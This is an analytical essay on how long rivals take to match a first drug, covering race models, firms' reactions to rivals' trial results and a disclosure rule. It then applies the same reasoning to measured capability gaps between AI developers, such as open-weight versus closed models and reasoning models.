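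The example probably exaggerates how much of the risk is shared, because bad targets cause almost 90% of its failures. Roughly half of real drug failures are due to lack of efficacy, and some of those are caused by the molecule rather than the target. The middle column below gives the results if bad targets cause half of all failures. The target then works 55% of the time, and each drug on a working target succeeds 18% of the time.

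| Companies working on the target | Independent risks | Half of failures due to the target | Nearly 90% due to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| 5 | 20% | 36% | 84% |
| 10 | 41% | 65% | 99% |

Each figure is the chance that a first success is followed by a second. The FDA researchers found that just over a third of first drugs had a follow-on drug. The middle column reaches that share with five companies per target, and the last column nearly reaches it with two. The count therefore doesn't rule out widespread racing, but it doesn't fit ten companies pursuing every target and sharing most of the risk.

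Economists have built both kinds of risk into their models. In Moscarini and Squintani (2010), *Competitive experimentation with private information*, a firm's success rate depends on the promise of the project, which is the same for all firms, and on the firm's own efficiency. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, pointed out that a rival's progress then makes the rival more likely to win, but the project may also be easier than it looked: "If you can do that, why not me?" Glaxo's research director reacted in much this way to burimamide.

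Shared uncertainty also affects when firms give up. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Startups and Upstarts*, modelled a project that is either feasible for both of two firms or impossible for both. Staying in the race costs c a year, the prize is worth V, and a feasible project succeeds at a rate of λ a year. If p is a firm's current estimate of the chance that the project is feasible, continuing is worthwhile as long as

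p × λ × V > c

If the cost is $50 million a year, the prize is $5 billion and λ is 0.1, a firm should quit once p falls below 10%. If p starts at 50% and the firm works alone without success, p falls to 10% after 22 years. With two firms that watch each other, this takes 11 years, because each also learns from the other's lack of success. Parallel work can therefore make companies abandon a class sooner.

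If firms also have private information, they may quit almost together even when their costs differ. Moscarini and Squintani explain that each firm takes the other's presence as a sign that the other has good news. When one leaves, the survivor realises that it was too optimistic and may leave at once. Their example is "fifth-generation" computers, which teams in Japan, the United States and Europe began developing in the 1980s and abandoned in the early 1990s.

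Awaya and Krishna found that a startup can win more often than a better-informed established firm, because the established firm quits early when it gets bad news, while a startup with good news stays in. If the startup wins after the established firm has left, there is no second drug, even though two firms began the race.

### Late starts and early exits

The race table assumes that differences in start dates are random. If one firm has a known head start, the average lag is longer, but only slightly so when the head start is short. With two firms and an s of 2 years, a one-year head start raises the average lag from 2.3 to 2.4 years. A three-year head start raises it to 3.4, and the firm that started later still wins 14% of the time. With a six-year head start, the average lag is 6.0 years, so chance adds almost nothing to it.

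Firms also choose when to start. In *Pioneer, Early Follower or Late Entrant*, Chen, Ishida and Mukherjee (2022) modeled both the pressure to enter before a rival and the benefit of waiting to learn from one. In their model, the advantage shifts over time from the first firm to enter to the second, so some firms in a market could race to enter while others wait.

A firm that falls behind may stop. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) studied a project that is profitable for one firm but not for two that both continue to the end. A firm's success rate rises with experience, and neither firm can work faster than the other. The firm with a head start, however small, will be the first to have enough experience to make continuing worthwhile even against a rival. Both firms foresee this, so the later one drops out immediately.

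The result changes if the follower can overtake the leader. When research has separate stages, a follower may complete a stage first and become more likely to win, so it has a reason to keep going. Drug development has such stages, and followers sometimes overtake leaders, as Merck did with its diabetes drug.

Doraszelski also objected to the prediction that followers give up or fall further behind. After the company Celera Genomics challenged the Human Genome Project in 1998, the project sped up its work and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. In his model, the follower eventually works harder than the leader, because the leader can rely more on the knowledge it already has. This would make the lag shorter than the difference in starting positions suggests.

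Most of these models also assume the loser earns nothing, which is unrealistic for drugs. A rival with a different molecule usually has its own patent and can sell its drug even if it finishes second, so it has more reason to continue. But a small market, such as an orphan drug's, may not cover two companies' costs.

When followers do quit, measured lags become shorter. Suppose two firms race with an s of 2 years, and the slower one quits if it is more than three years behind. Then 29% of classes have no second drug. In the rest, the average lag is 1.4 years, compared with 2.3 if neither firm ever quit, although neither has worked any faster.

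The lag also affects the number of firms, which is fixed in the formulas. A quick rival cuts into the first drug's sales, and DiMasi and Paquette cite research suggesting that this competition can reduce profits at least as much as generics do. If companies expect rivals to arrive within a year, they have less to gain from being first, and fewer of them may try to develop a drug in the class.

### Proposed causes of the fall

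DiMasi and Paquette offered several explanations for the shorter waits in the United States. Each would change a different part of the models.

| Proposed cause | What it would change |
|---|---|
| Design of drugs for known targets, in place of random screening | More firms on the same target, with start dates closer together |
| Growth of biotechnology companies | More firms |
| Faster spread of scientific information | Less time to notice a success; start dates closer together |
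| The 1984 law that eased the entry of generics | Fewer late starters; shorter development times as firms hurry |
| Cost control by insurers (managed care) | A larger share of the prize for the second drug, so fewer firms quit |
| Growing drug sales | A larger prize, so more firms and more room for a second drug |
| Faster arrival of new classes that replace old ones | Fewer late starters; shorter development times |

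They had some evidence that both the number of competitors and the size of the prize had grown. New drug approvals became less concentrated in the 1990s, despite a wave of mergers, as more companies won their first approval. Drugs introduced in the early 1990s also had substantially higher worldwide lifetime sales, adjusted for inflation, than those introduced in the early 1980s.

More firms alone probably can't explain a fall from ten years to about one, since going from two finishers to ten only halves the gap in the bell-curve model. Closer start dates can shorten the lag much more. With an s of 2 years, the average lag falls from 10.5 years to 2.3 if a rival starts alongside the leader instead of when the leader wins approval. Better drug design and faster spread of science both bring start dates closer together, so they are the most promising explanations for the largest part of the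 fall.

The timing also favours them over the 1984 law. If each stage took the average time, the rivals that were in Phase III when a class opened in 1985–89 had begun human trials by about 1979 to 1983. The law could have made their makers hurry, but it can't be why they started the work. Insurers' pressure in the 1990s came too late to prompt many of the rivals that were in Phase III by the middle of that decade, though it may have given their makers a reason to continue.

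The law and the faster replacement of old classes could also have lowered the median by discouraging late starters, even if no second drug reached the market sooner.

One trend could have the opposite effect. Industry managers told DiMasi and Paquette that companies were increasingly trying to make the best drug in a class, which makes finishing first less important. Such a company might accept longer trials to show that its drug is better, which would widen the spread of finishing times.

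### The same trend in other industries

The wait for competitors had been shrinking for much longer in other industries. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, found that it fell from about three decades around 1900 to about three years by 1967–86. The handbook chapter *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012) also reports that competitors seem to imitate or replace new products faster than they used to.

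Agarwal and Gort saw reasons the wait might grow as well as reasons it might shrink. They attribute its decline mainly to easier transfer of knowledge and skills between firms, which reduced the first company's cost advantage. Skilled workers changed employers more readily, and technical information spread faster. There were also more potential competitors, including foreign companies, and growing markets had more room for them.

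Some of these explanations overlap with DiMasi and Paquette's, but they don't require a race. A company that can hire its rival's engineers and read about its methods can copy a finished product sooner, which shortens both parts of the imitation formula. Most of the fall also came before modern biotechnology, managed care or the 1984 law, so none of these can be its general cause.

Drugs were late to follow this trend. In classes opened in the 1970s, the second drug still came more than eight years after the first, on average. Easier copying helps less with drugs because a rival with a new molecule must still run its own trials. Easier copying therefore can't explain why some classes opened in 1995–98 had a second drug within a year.

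## How firms react to rivals' trial results

The models of shared risk assume that companies learn from one another's successes and failures. The lag depends partly on how soon real companies act on such news.

The oldest evidence, on research spending, comes from *Racing to Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994), which used internal data on individual research programmes from ten major drug companies. If each company were trying to match its rivals, its spending should rise when theirs did. But once Cockburn and Henderson allowed for developments that affected all the companies, such as new scientific opportunities, only a weak correlation remained.

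This result favours shared science over a quick response to rivals as an explanation, which the development records did not settle. But if one company publishes a striking result and all the others react, they could appear to be responding to an outside development. Cockburn and Henderson also accept that their test would miss some forms of strategic behaviour.

Cockburn and Henderson found signs that knowledge spreads between drug companies. A company's own research was more productive when its rivals were getting good results, the opposite of what we would expect if each discovery left less for the others to find. Four drug companies and the Sloan Foundation funded the work, according to the paper's catalogue record, and the industry had an interest in showing that it did not waste money on races. The data also come from a time when much less information about trials was public.

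### When a rival fails

In the spring of 2018, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacodastat, which blocks an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO inhibitor, citing that failure. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of another IDO inhibitor, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) measured how often companies react this way. The study covers about 10,600 projects, each consisting of one drug for one disease, that entered Phase II between 1997 and 2014. It counts a rival's failure only if the rival had reached Phase II and no drug with the same target had yet won approval for that disease. It therefore covers the period that matters most for the lag, before a class has an approved drug.

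The method is a form of difference-in-differences, which compares changes in a group that receives some news with changes in a group that doesn't. Krieger compared companies that had learned of a rival's failure in the previous six months with companies that had not, for projects that treated the same disease and had spent equally long in Phase II. The model is

rate of quitting after the news = usual rate × e^β

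where β measures the reaction. When the rival's drug had the same target and treated the same disease, β was 0.739. Since e^0.739 is 2.09, the rate of quitting rose by 109%. When the failed drug had the same target but treated a different disease, the rate rose by only 17%. When it treated the same disease through a different target, there was no clear change on average, although companies with few competitors became more likely to continue. So the bad news about a shared target usually outweighed the benefit of having one competitor fewer.

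Most projects continue even when a close rival's failure doubles the rate at which companies quit. In an average quarter, companies officially ended 1.2% of the projects in the sample. At that rate, about 5% of companies would quit in the six months after a close rival's failure, compared with 2.4% otherwise. Companies often let a project lapse without announcing it, so Krieger also counted projects with no further reported activity. By that measure, the quarterly rate was 4% and the reaction was similar, which implies that about 16% would quit within six months instead of 8%.

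Two companies may also quit at about the same time without learning anything from each other. If their drugs act on the same bad target, both trials will fail, and whichever company announces second will look as if it reacted to the first. Krieger tested for this by looking only at projects early in Phase II, such as those in the first 6 quarters. The median Phase II trial lasts about 10 quarters, so few of these companies would have had final results of their own, yet they reacted about as strongly. The result also held without projects whose own trials were about to end, and without projects that shared a target with an already approved drug.

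These checks make shared fate unlikely to explain most of the effect, but they can't rule it out entirely. Krieger cites a review of AstraZeneca projects in which about half of the safety failures in human trials were related to the drug's target. Side effects can appear well before a trial ends, so two companies testing drugs against the same target could both see the same problem early.

Companies that had entered Phase II before the failed rival reacted at least as strongly as those that had entered after it. But companies already in Phase III showed no reaction when a rival failed in Phase II, presumably because they had better evidence from their own patients.

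Krieger estimates that learning from rivals caused 129 of the 2,550 terminations in the sample and redirected more than $2 billion of research spending. The estimate excludes any effect on which projects companies start. It also can't show whether companies were right to stop, and some may have abandoned a drug that would have worked.

Rivals can also make a target more attractive. A company can start a trial, watch its rivals' trials and stop early if those fail, so it risks less money than it would alone. Krieger found that companies with more than five rivals on the same target quit 24% more often at any given point in Phase II. This fits the idea that companies test riskier drugs when they expect to learn from rivals' results, though they may also crowd into targets that turn out to be poor.

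### When a rival gets ahead

A company whose drug looks promising in animal tests must decide whether to take it into human trials. In *Rival Signals and Project Selection*, Markou, Kavadias and Oraiopoulos studied how this decision varied with the number of rival projects for the same disease and how far those rivals had advanced. Their sample covers 9,041 projects at the 15 largest drug companies from 1999 to 2016. The companies took 4,981 of these into human trials, and 340 of those had won FDA approval by the end of the period.

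Their online appendix gives separate estimates for each stage. The table shows the change, in percentage points, for each additional rival project. The figures in parentheses could fairly easily be due to chance.

| Stage of the rival project | Chance of entering Phase I | Chance of going on to Phase II | Chance of eventual approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | −0.4 | (0.0) | (−0.1) |
| Phase I | +0.5 | −1.1 | (−0.5) |
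| Phase II | +0.8 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Phase III | +0.9 | (+0.4) | +1.0 |
| Under regulatory review | (+0.3) | (+3.4) | +5.2 |

A company deciding whether to start human trials was less likely to do so if many competitors were still in preclinical work, but more likely if many were already testing their drugs in people. Once its own drug was in Phase I, other drugs in Phase I became a deterrent. Markou and colleagues' explanation is that any rival project is a sign of competition, but one that is further along is also evidence that the disease is treatable.

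The published paper finds that information from a rival's Phase I or II work makes a company more likely to proceed, while information from a rival's preclinical work makes it less likely to. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Drug trials* (2023), a summary of the study, omits this difference and says that any information from before a rival completes Phase II makes a company more likely to proceed.

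The last column of the table suggests that companies react too soon. Rival drugs in Phases I and II encouraged them to start trials, but the drugs they chose were no more likely to win approval, and perhaps slightly less. The chance of success was higher only when rival drugs had already got through Phase II.

A follower that waits until its rival completes Phase II has much better information but, at average stage lengths, finishes 5.9 years behind. If it starts during the rival's Phase I, it finishes at most 2.3 years behind.

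The association with success doesn't prove that companies learned from their rivals. If several drugs for a disease have reached Phase III, the disease is probably one that drugs can treat, so another drug is more likely to work even if its maker learned nothing from the others. Markou and colleagues got similar results when they compared projects for the same disease, which removes the effect of lasting differences between diseases. A scientific advance that helped every company at once is harder to rule out. The study also counts projects at each stage rather than tracking how companies reacted to particular announcements. It covers only very large companies, and it treats projects for the same disease as rivals even if the drugs have different targets.

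In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues separated those two kinds of rival. They used commercial databases of drugs and trials from 2010 to 2019 to estimate how a company's chance of starting a Phase II trial in a given month changed with the Phase II results other companies had reported.

| Results reported by other companies | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
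| Drugs with the same mechanism of action | +1.65 | −1.17 |
| Drugs in the same therapeutic class | −1.08 | +1.86 |

Each figure is the change in percentage points when the number of results rises by one standard deviation. A therapeutic class here means drugs for similar conditions, whatever their mechanism. A success with the same mechanism encouraged other companies, while a success by a competitor for the same patients discouraged them. Failures had the opposite effects. The estimate for a competitor's success is the least certain of the four.

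The directions of the estimates make sense, but their sizes can't all apply to a typical drug. Companies started a Phase II trial for only about 1% of the drugs in any month, so a fall of 1.17 percentage points would take the average chance below zero.

These results help explain the findings on late-stage rivals in Markou and colleagues' study. A rival drug in Phase III is both a competitor and evidence about what works. Their figures combine the two effects, and the effect of the evidence was larger.

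### Why better information can make firms wait

If a rival's result is valuable, a company may prefer to see it before paying for its own trial. Cunningham and colleagues use a model with two companies and two periods to show how this can happen. Suppose that a Phase II trial costs $20 million, and that a drug that passes is worth $100 million and has a 30% chance of doing so. Starting now is worth

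0.3 × 100 − 20 = $10 million

A rival is about to test a drug for the same target. There is a 50% chance that the two drugs will succeed or fail together, and otherwise their results are independent. If the rival succeeds, the company's chance of success rises from 30% to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65%, and its trial is worth 0.65 × $100 million − $20 million = $45 million. If the rival fails, the company's chance falls to 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%, and the trial isn't worth running. If the company is certain to see the rival's result, waiting is therefore worth 0.3 × $45 million = $13.5 million, before counting the cost of delay.

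Suppose that waiting costs 20% of the value. This is realistic for a delay of two or three years, which would use up about a fifth of the usual 11 to 12 years of patent protection on the market. If the rival's result becomes public with probability α, and the company otherwise runs its trial without that information, waiting is worth

0.8 × (13.5α + 10 × (1 − α)) = 8 + 2.8α

At α = 0.68 this comes to $9.9 million, so the company should start now. If α rises to 0.78, it comes to $10.2 million and the company should wait. These numbers were chosen to make the two options almost equally good, so a modest increase in disclosure changes the company's decision.

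The rival can make the same calculation, and if both wait, neither learns anything. The model has two kinds of solution. In one, a company goes first and the other waits. In the other, each starts immediately with some probability γ, which has to make starting and waiting equally attractive. If the rival also waits, the company just starts a period late, which is worth $8 million, so

γ × (8 + 2.8α) + (1 − γ) × 8 = 10

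which gives γ = 0.71/α. Each company starts immediately 92% of the time when α is 0.78, and 71% of the time when every result becomes public. When α is below 0.71, both always start immediately.

Companies can have a reason to wait even when their drugs are scientifically unrelated. If a market can support only one profitable drug, a company may wait until it knows whether its competitor has succeeded. More disclosure makes this kind of waiting more attractive too.

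### The 2017 disclosure rule

Cunningham and colleagues used a change in American rules to test the model. Before 2017, companies did not have to publish trial results for a drug that never won approval, so they could keep many failures private. Under the Final Rule, which applies to trials completed from 18 January 2017, companies generally have to report results whether or not the drug wins approval. The table compares industry trials before and after the change. It groups the reporting figures by the year a trial ended and the other figures by the year it began.

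| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Phase II results public within two years | 68% | 78% |
| Successful trials only | 85% | 92% |
| Unsuccessful trials only | 60% | 75% |
| Median length of a Phase II trial | about 700 days | about 900 days |
| Phase I trials with a follow-up trial within a year | almost 70% | under 50% |
| Active sites in a Phase II cancer trial after two years | about 8 | under 4 |

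Companies published more results, especially failures, and many did so around the new one-year deadline. But their trials took longer. They waited longer after Phase I before starting another trial of the same drug, and they ran their cancer trials at fewer hospitals and clinics. More sites would have cost more but given them more data sooner.

The rule very probably caused the increase in reporting, because reporting jumped right at the deadline. It is harder to show that the rule caused the slowdown. Every company came under it at the same time, so comparing the years before and after can't separate its effect from other changes, such as rising costs or new ways of running trials. Trials had already begun to slow slightly in 2015 and 2016. Companies may have been preparing for the rule, which regulators had announced in 2014, or something else may have been slowing trials.

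Trials run by universities and other non-industry sponsors slowed down little or not at all, although their reporting rate within two years rose even more than that of commercial trials, from about 20% to about 60%. This makes it less likely that the paperwork delayed everyone, but a problem could still have affected only commercial trials. The pandemic doesn't explain the slowdown, which also appears in data that end in March 2020.

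In a more specific test, Cunningham and colleagues counted, for each cancer trial, the related drugs with a completed Phase II trial whose results were not yet public. If companies wait for information, they should slow down when this number is high, and more so once they can expect to see the results. Before 2017, the number made no clear difference. After 2017, when the number was twice as high, a trial's chance of finishing in a given month was lower by roughly a third of a percentage point (the average chance was 1.8%), and the trial had fewer sites.

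Targets with many pending results are usually popular, and their trials may be slow because they compete for the same patients. The pattern remained when the study also controlled for the number of trials companies had started and completed, which partly answers this objection.

The motive for finishing trials slowly is still uncertain. A company may be waiting to learn from a rival's results, or it may want to keep its own results from competitors, because the deadline for reporting them runs from the trial's completion. Cunningham and colleagues mention both motives. Either would slow trials, but only a company waiting to learn from its rival would deliberately let the rival go first.

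Krieger's study assumed that companies don't delay their trials to learn from others, because they would lose patent time. That study and the one by Cunningham and colleagues may both be right about their own periods. Krieger's data end in 2014, when companies could still hide many failures, and Cunningham and colleagues also found no sign that pending results slowed companies down before 2017.

### The company that goes first

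Waiting works only if another company runs the first trial, paying for information that its rivals can use. In *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the value of this information. For each drug candidate, they added up the sales of its successors, meaning later candidates with a molecule similar to it but not to any earlier drug.

Drug candidates whose molecules differed most from earlier ones were less likely to reach the market, but their successors had higher total sales. Most of the successors' sales came from drugs that followed a failed candidate.

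In the late 1970s the Japanese company Sankyo developed compactin, the first statin tested in animals. It lowered cholesterol, but Sankyo dropped it because of adverse effects. Merck then developed a similar molecule, lovastatin, and sold it as Mevacor, the first approved statin and the one that Marcia Angell called innovative. Merck was following Sankyo, but comparisons of approval dates leave compactin out because it was never approved.

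Frankel and colleagues then asked whether companies take the value of such lessons into account. If they did, they would accept lower expected sales from novel drugs, so novel candidates would enter human trials more often and those that won approval would sell less. But among candidates for the same disease in the same year, companies were less likely to take the novel ones into human trials, and the novel drugs that won approval earned substantially more. Companies seem to demand a higher return from novel drugs because they give little weight to what they could learn from them.

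Firms were especially selective in fields where competitors were doing a lot of research and could use the lessons too. They were less selective in fields where one drug usually leads to many others.

A similar molecule doesn't prove that one company learned from another, since both may have reached it independently. The approved novel drugs may also have earned more because they faced less competition, and Frankel and colleagues accept that other factors could contribute. They measure the novelty of molecules, so a drug can count as novel even if its target is old. But if they are right, companies open fewer new areas than they would if they could keep what they learn to themselves. Some drug classes may then never get a first drug, and would be missing from any count of lags.

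### Openness and the lag

Published results can shorten the lag by bringing more companies to a target, or lengthen it by leading a company to let its rival go first. In the two-company example, both drugs succeed in 0.3 × 0.65 = 19.5% of cases whether or not one company waits, so waiting only delays the second drug. If both companies start immediately, none of these pairs has a lag. In the solution where each company decides at random whether to wait, 15% of the pairs have a lag of one period when α is 0.78, and 41% do when every result becomes public.

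The example leaves out companies that the published results would attract. The race model gives a rough comparison of the two effects. If finishing times have a spread of two years, adding a third company that starts at the same time and finishes cuts the average lag from 2.3 years to 1.7, while delaying one of two companies by three years raises it to 3.4. More openness can therefore lengthen the lag even though it helps companies choose better drugs.

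A delay that affects every company equally leaves the lag unchanged, so the longer trials after 2017 don't by themselves imply longer lags. A drug that entered Phase II in 2017 and spent the average time in each stage would have won approval in about 2025, so counts of approval dates are only now beginning to include companies that planned under the new rule.

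## Measured gaps between AI developers

The lag between a first drug and its rival ends on the day the FDA approves the second drug. AI has no equivalent event, so anyone who measures the lag between developers has to decide what counts as matching a capability. Most researchers use scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. On this definition, a second developer has matched the leader when one of its models scores as high as the leader's.

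Most published estimates compare closed models, which developers run on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The leading closed models are American and nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so comparing open models with closed ones gives much the same result as comparing China with the United States. The estimated gap is usually three to eight months.

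### Open-weight and Chinese models

The simplest formula comes from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*:

gap = D − T

D is the release date of an open-weight model, and T is the date a closed model first reached the same score. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a model that OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier. But by then the best closed model had reached 60 on the same index, while GLM-5.2 scored 51. The formula leaves out the time open models will need to get from 51 to 60, much as truncation leaves slow rivals out of a drug count.

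The research group Epoch AI deals with part of this problem by measuring the gap every day, so the gap keeps growing until followers release something better. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI (2026) took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11).

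Epoch AI resampled the benchmark scores many times and used a generous rule, counting an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the older model's, the average gap grows to six months.

That choice probably explains much of why this result differs from another of the group's. Epoch AI compared Chinese models with American ones from 2023 to about the end of 2025 and found an average gap of seven months, with a range of four to 14. To count as caught up in that comparison, a Chinese model had to score within one point of the American one, which is closer to the rule that gives six months.

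The choice of tests matters even more. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. CAISI used a method from educational testing, in which a model's chance of solving a task depends on its ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Fitting this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks gives each model a single ability score. By that measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results, so its eight-month estimate is less likely to be skewed by the choice of benchmarks.

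The gap also varies between skills. In July, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to an American model released six months earlier, but on cyberattack tasks it matched one released only four months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AISI, 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, also reports a four-month gap on 70 short tasks, but a gap of almost seven months on simulated attacks against whole networks. The institute treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it had only a few such simulations.

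Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, reports that the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026 and concludes that the gap had "effectively closed". The figure appears to come from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Arena's ratings work like those in chess, where the difference between two ratings implies a win rate but a percentage of a rating has little meaning. Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and Alibaba's had 1,449, so voters should prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time. Voters may see little difference between two chatbots even if one is far better at writing software or breaking into networks.

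Evidence is mixed on whether the gap is shrinking. Epoch AI earlier estimated an average gap of three months for 2023 to October 2025, so its overall figure has grown slightly. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was smallest around January 2025. On Arena, closed models' lead over open ones rose from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. On cyberattack tasks, UK AISI measured a drop in the gap from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of 6–7 months, based on different tests.

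The newest figures are from December 2026, when *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The changes from earlier figures are no larger than the differences between methods, so they don't establish a trend.

### The lag between the leading companies

The drug lag ends when any second company succeeds, wherever it is based. Comparisons between open and closed models leave out the leader's closest rivals, which are usually other American companies with closed models. A better equivalent is the time until any other developer's model reaches the leader's score. The table gives this time for eight models that set records, based on scores Epoch AI published in May 2026.

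| Record-setting model | ECI score | Released | First match by another developer | Lag (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 147.3 | 16 April 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 84 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150.0 | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.5 | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 154.2 | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
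| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 155.9 | 5 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 156.6 | 19 February 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 157.7 | 5 March 2026 | None by 28 May 2026 | More than 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 159.4 | 23 April 2026 | None by 28 May 2026 | More than 35 |

The six completed lags have a median of about 40 days. The median rises to 56 days when estimated with a survival curve that also includes the two unfinished lags. Both figures are well below the four months for open-weight models.

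Two weeks is too short for Google to have built Gemini 3.1 Pro in response to GPT-5.3 Codex. Both companies must already have been working on their models, just as Merck was already developing Vioxx when the FDA approved Celebrex.

However, most of these records are small steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the previous record by 0.7 points, while the uncertainty in each score spans around ten points, so some of the "matches" could be due to chance. A small step is also easy to match, whereas a drug company can't enter a class by slightly improving on its last attempt. Larger advances have taken longer to match. No Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 on the index until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release.

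### Reasoning models

A new way of building models resembles a new drug class more closely than a small rise in an average score does. Reasoning models are the clearest recent example. They write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Developers train them by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely.

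OpenAI released the first such models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the top ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. The table shows how soon three other developers followed. Its scores come from two editions of the index, which can differ by a few tenths of a point for the same model.

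| Model | Developer | Released | Days after o1-preview | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 136.6 |
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 | – |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 96 | 142.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 | – |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 139.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 | 141.6 |
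| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 194 | 144.6 |

The lag depends on what a rival has to match. DeepSeek had a reasoning model of some kind after 69 days, and its full model, R1, beat o1-mini's score after 130 days. Nobody beat the full o1's score until Gemini 2.5 Pro, 98 days after o1's release. That lag is 194 days if counted from September, when OpenAI published test results for o1.

Even R1's position is debatable. Stanford HAI writes that R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, but it scored about three points below o1 on Epoch AI's index, although their uncertainty ranges overlap slightly (136.9 to 141.2 for R1 and 140.9 to 143.7 for o1).

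There is some evidence that two of the rivals had begun related work before September 2024. That February, DeepSeek published a paper on mathematical reasoning that introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used to train R1. In July, Google DeepMind announced that its systems had reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. One of the systems had learned to write proofs in a formal language through reinforcement learning. There is no comparably clear public record of such work at Anthropic.

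Neither case proves that the company was already building a general reasoning model. DeepSeek could have had the algorithm and decided to use it on a larger scale only after seeing o1. OpenAI hid o1's intermediate steps from users and disclosed little about its training beyond the use of reinforcement learning, so rivals mainly learned that the approach worked. Glaxo's research director had learned much the same from the lecture on burimamide.

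If a rival drug came out 69 days after the first, its development must have begun before the first drug's release, because human trials alone take years. Reinforcement learning on top of an existing language model can take only weeks, so DeepSeek could have started after OpenAI's release and still had a preview ready by late November. A short lag is therefore weaker evidence in AI than in medicine that the rival started before the first release.

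### Results that arrived together

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced, two days apart, that their systems had each scored 35 out of 42 points at the Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. According to Stanford HAI, Google had earned a silver-medal score of 28 points a year earlier, and its 2025 system worked in ordinary language within the contest's 4.5-hour time limit. Two days is too short to prepare such a system, so both companies had been working towards the same goal in parallel.

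Developers may have reached gold-medal standard further apart than the Olympiad results suggest, because the contest takes place only once a year. If one developer reaches that standard in February and another in June, both will demonstrate it in July, so the results show that both have the ability but not how far apart they acquired it. AFP reported in July 2026 that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores at that year's contest, and the same limitation applies to their results.

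In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. No such discovery had been published for either company to copy. But the shared announcement date doesn't show how far apart the two discoveries were. The companies also didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether both found the same weakness.

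In October 2026 OpenAI published a faster method for multiplying large matrices, the grids of numbers that much of computing relies on. Andreas Maier reported in November that outside researchers had since proved the result again. They knew the method existed and could read how it worked, so they were more like a generic manufacturer than a company with a follow-on drug. Their speed doesn't indicate how long they would have needed to find the method themselves.

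A short lag alone does not show that two developers worked in parallel, because the follower can also close a gap by hiring the leader's staff or training on the leader's outputs. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) think such training may have contributed significantly to Chinese models.

### Capabilities that nobody has matched

An average over many benchmarks can hide a skill that followers lack altogether. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on the 35 benchmarks the company published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. Those results suggest that Moonshot is a close follower.

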